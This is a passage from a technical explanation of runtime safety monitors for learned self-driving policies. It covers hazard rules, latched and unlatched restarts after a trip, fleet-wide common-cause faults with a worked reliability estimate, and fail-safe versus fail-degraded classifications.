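Designers can write boundaries for some of these hazards indirectly. A monitor could stop the car from entering an area that emergency services have marked on an electronic map. It could also limit the car's speed whenever visibility falls below a set distance, whatever the cause. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues suggest that large language models could propose further rules from regulations and incident reports, which people and formal tools would check.

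For the remaining hazards, the monitor may need a learned detector, which brings back missed failures and false alarms. The detector can still reduce the risk, but the designer can quote only a measured detection rate for those hazards, not a proof.

### Restarting after a trip

After the fallback takes over, the system needs a rule for when to return control to the policy. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two designs. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the plant is back in the safe set. A latched system waits for a separate release condition, such as a certain time, a certain position or a person's decision.

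Suppose the monitor adds a 1-metre margin and stops the car 1 metre short of the cyclist. At zero speed the braking distance is zero, so the car is in the safe set again. An unlatched system returns control to the policy, which still does not recognise the cyclist and drives the car forward. The monitor brakes again, and the car creeps forward in a series of jerks.

Auto GCAS uses a temporary latch. It completes the manoeuvre and returns control once the aircraft is on a course that clears the ground. This suits a pilot who was distracted or has regained consciousness. A driving policy may also do better after the monitor trips if the trigger has passed, such as when the cyclist has ridden away. But if the scene stays the same, the policy will probably make the same mistake again. A designer could allow one automatic return and then require a manual reset, much as some burner controls allow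 a few ignition attempts before lockout.

After the monitor triggers the fallback, the person who resets the car can check that the road is clear, the sensors are clean and the brakes work, and can read the monitor's record of the event. But they cannot repair the policy's weights, so if the policy caused the event, the fault may remain after the reset even though the scene has changed.

The other cars in the fleet have the same fault. *GURU* reports that systematic software faults common to every identical copy are the main common-cause concern in the digital control systems of nuclear plants. If each of 1,000 cars meets a particular trigger once in 10,000 hours of driving, the fleet meets it every 10 hours. If a monitor's chance of being out of order is 0.0044, the figure for the pipeline protection with a yearly test, some car in the fleet will meet the trigger without protection about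 every 2,300 hours, or 95 days of continuous operation.

After a trip stops one car, the operator can therefore keep every car out of the triggering condition, such as heavy smoke, until the developers have changed the policy and tested it. The developers should count each trip as a failure of the policy, even if nobody was hurt. Zheng and colleagues cite a warning that a filter which keeps correcting a controller's errors can prevent the controller from learning to avoid them.

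### The class of the whole assembly

Suppose the car has the braking rule, an independent LiDAR detector and a latched trip, and drives on quiet streets where stopping in the lane poses no unreasonable risk. This system is fail-safe for any wrong command from the policy that would drive the car straight into a stationary obstacle. The designer does not have to list the faults in the weights that could cause one. But the obstacle must be tall enough for guaranteed detection at the car's speed, the brakes must achieve the assumed deceleration, and the LiDAR, monitor, switch and fallback must all work.

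With a different fallback, the assembly would belong to a different class for the same faults. If the fallback could drive the car slowly to its destination, the assembly would be fail-degraded. If the machine were a drone and the fallback made it hover until an operator took over, the assembly would be fail-active. It would be fail-operational only if the fallback matched the policy's full performance, and then the designer would have little need for the policy.

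On a motorway, the braking fallback might achieve only a minimal risk condition, in which case the car would not be fail-safe. On any road, the fail-safe claim does not cover a child who runs in front of the car, smoke that blinds the LiDAR, or a fire scene with no obstacle in the lane.
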